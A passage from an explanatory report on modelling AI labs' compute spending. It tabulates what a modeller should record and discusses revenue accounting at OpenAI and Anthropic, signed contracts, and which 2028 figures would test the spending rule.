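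### What a modeller should record

A modeller needs to write down more than a growth rate for anyone else to check the spending assumption.

| Item | What to record | Entry for the model above |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Which companies, realized or annualized, and whether cloud partners' share is included | Yearly sales of OpenAI and Anthropic, as each reports them |
| Spending | One run, a lab's compute bill or industry capex, and how one converts to another | The two labs' compute bills, with a constant share for the largest run |
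| Lag | Which year's revenue sets the budget, and how much spending contracts already fix | Last year's or next year's revenue, with no contracts |
| Outside funding | How much, whether it recurs, and when the labs must repay it | $200 billion, once, with no repayment |
| Test | What result would change the rule | The compute bill in 2028, compared with sales |

The revenue entry needs care because the labs account differently for sales through cloud platforms. OpenAI books only its share of these sales, while Anthropic books the full price. If customers on those platforms switched from OpenAI to Anthropic, combined revenue would rise even if they paid no more. The spending multiple would then fall without any change in how the labs set their budgets.

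The lag entry should include signed contracts. Adding the $70 billion Anthropic owes within 12 months would correct much of the revenue-tied rule's error for 2027.

Compute spending in 2028 should show whether the labs are following the mixed rule or the trend. Spending in 2027 will not, because the two forecasts for that year differ by only 6 percent. If 2028 revenue is near $462 billion and the labs spend about $700 billion on compute, investors will have supplied far more than $200 billion, and the model's funding limit is too low. If the labs spend closer to $280 billion, they are paying for compute out of current revenue. A modeller could lower the limit sooner if lenders began to demand much more than the 8.5 percent they charged on Anthropic's unsupported debt, or if a lab had to abandon a share sale.
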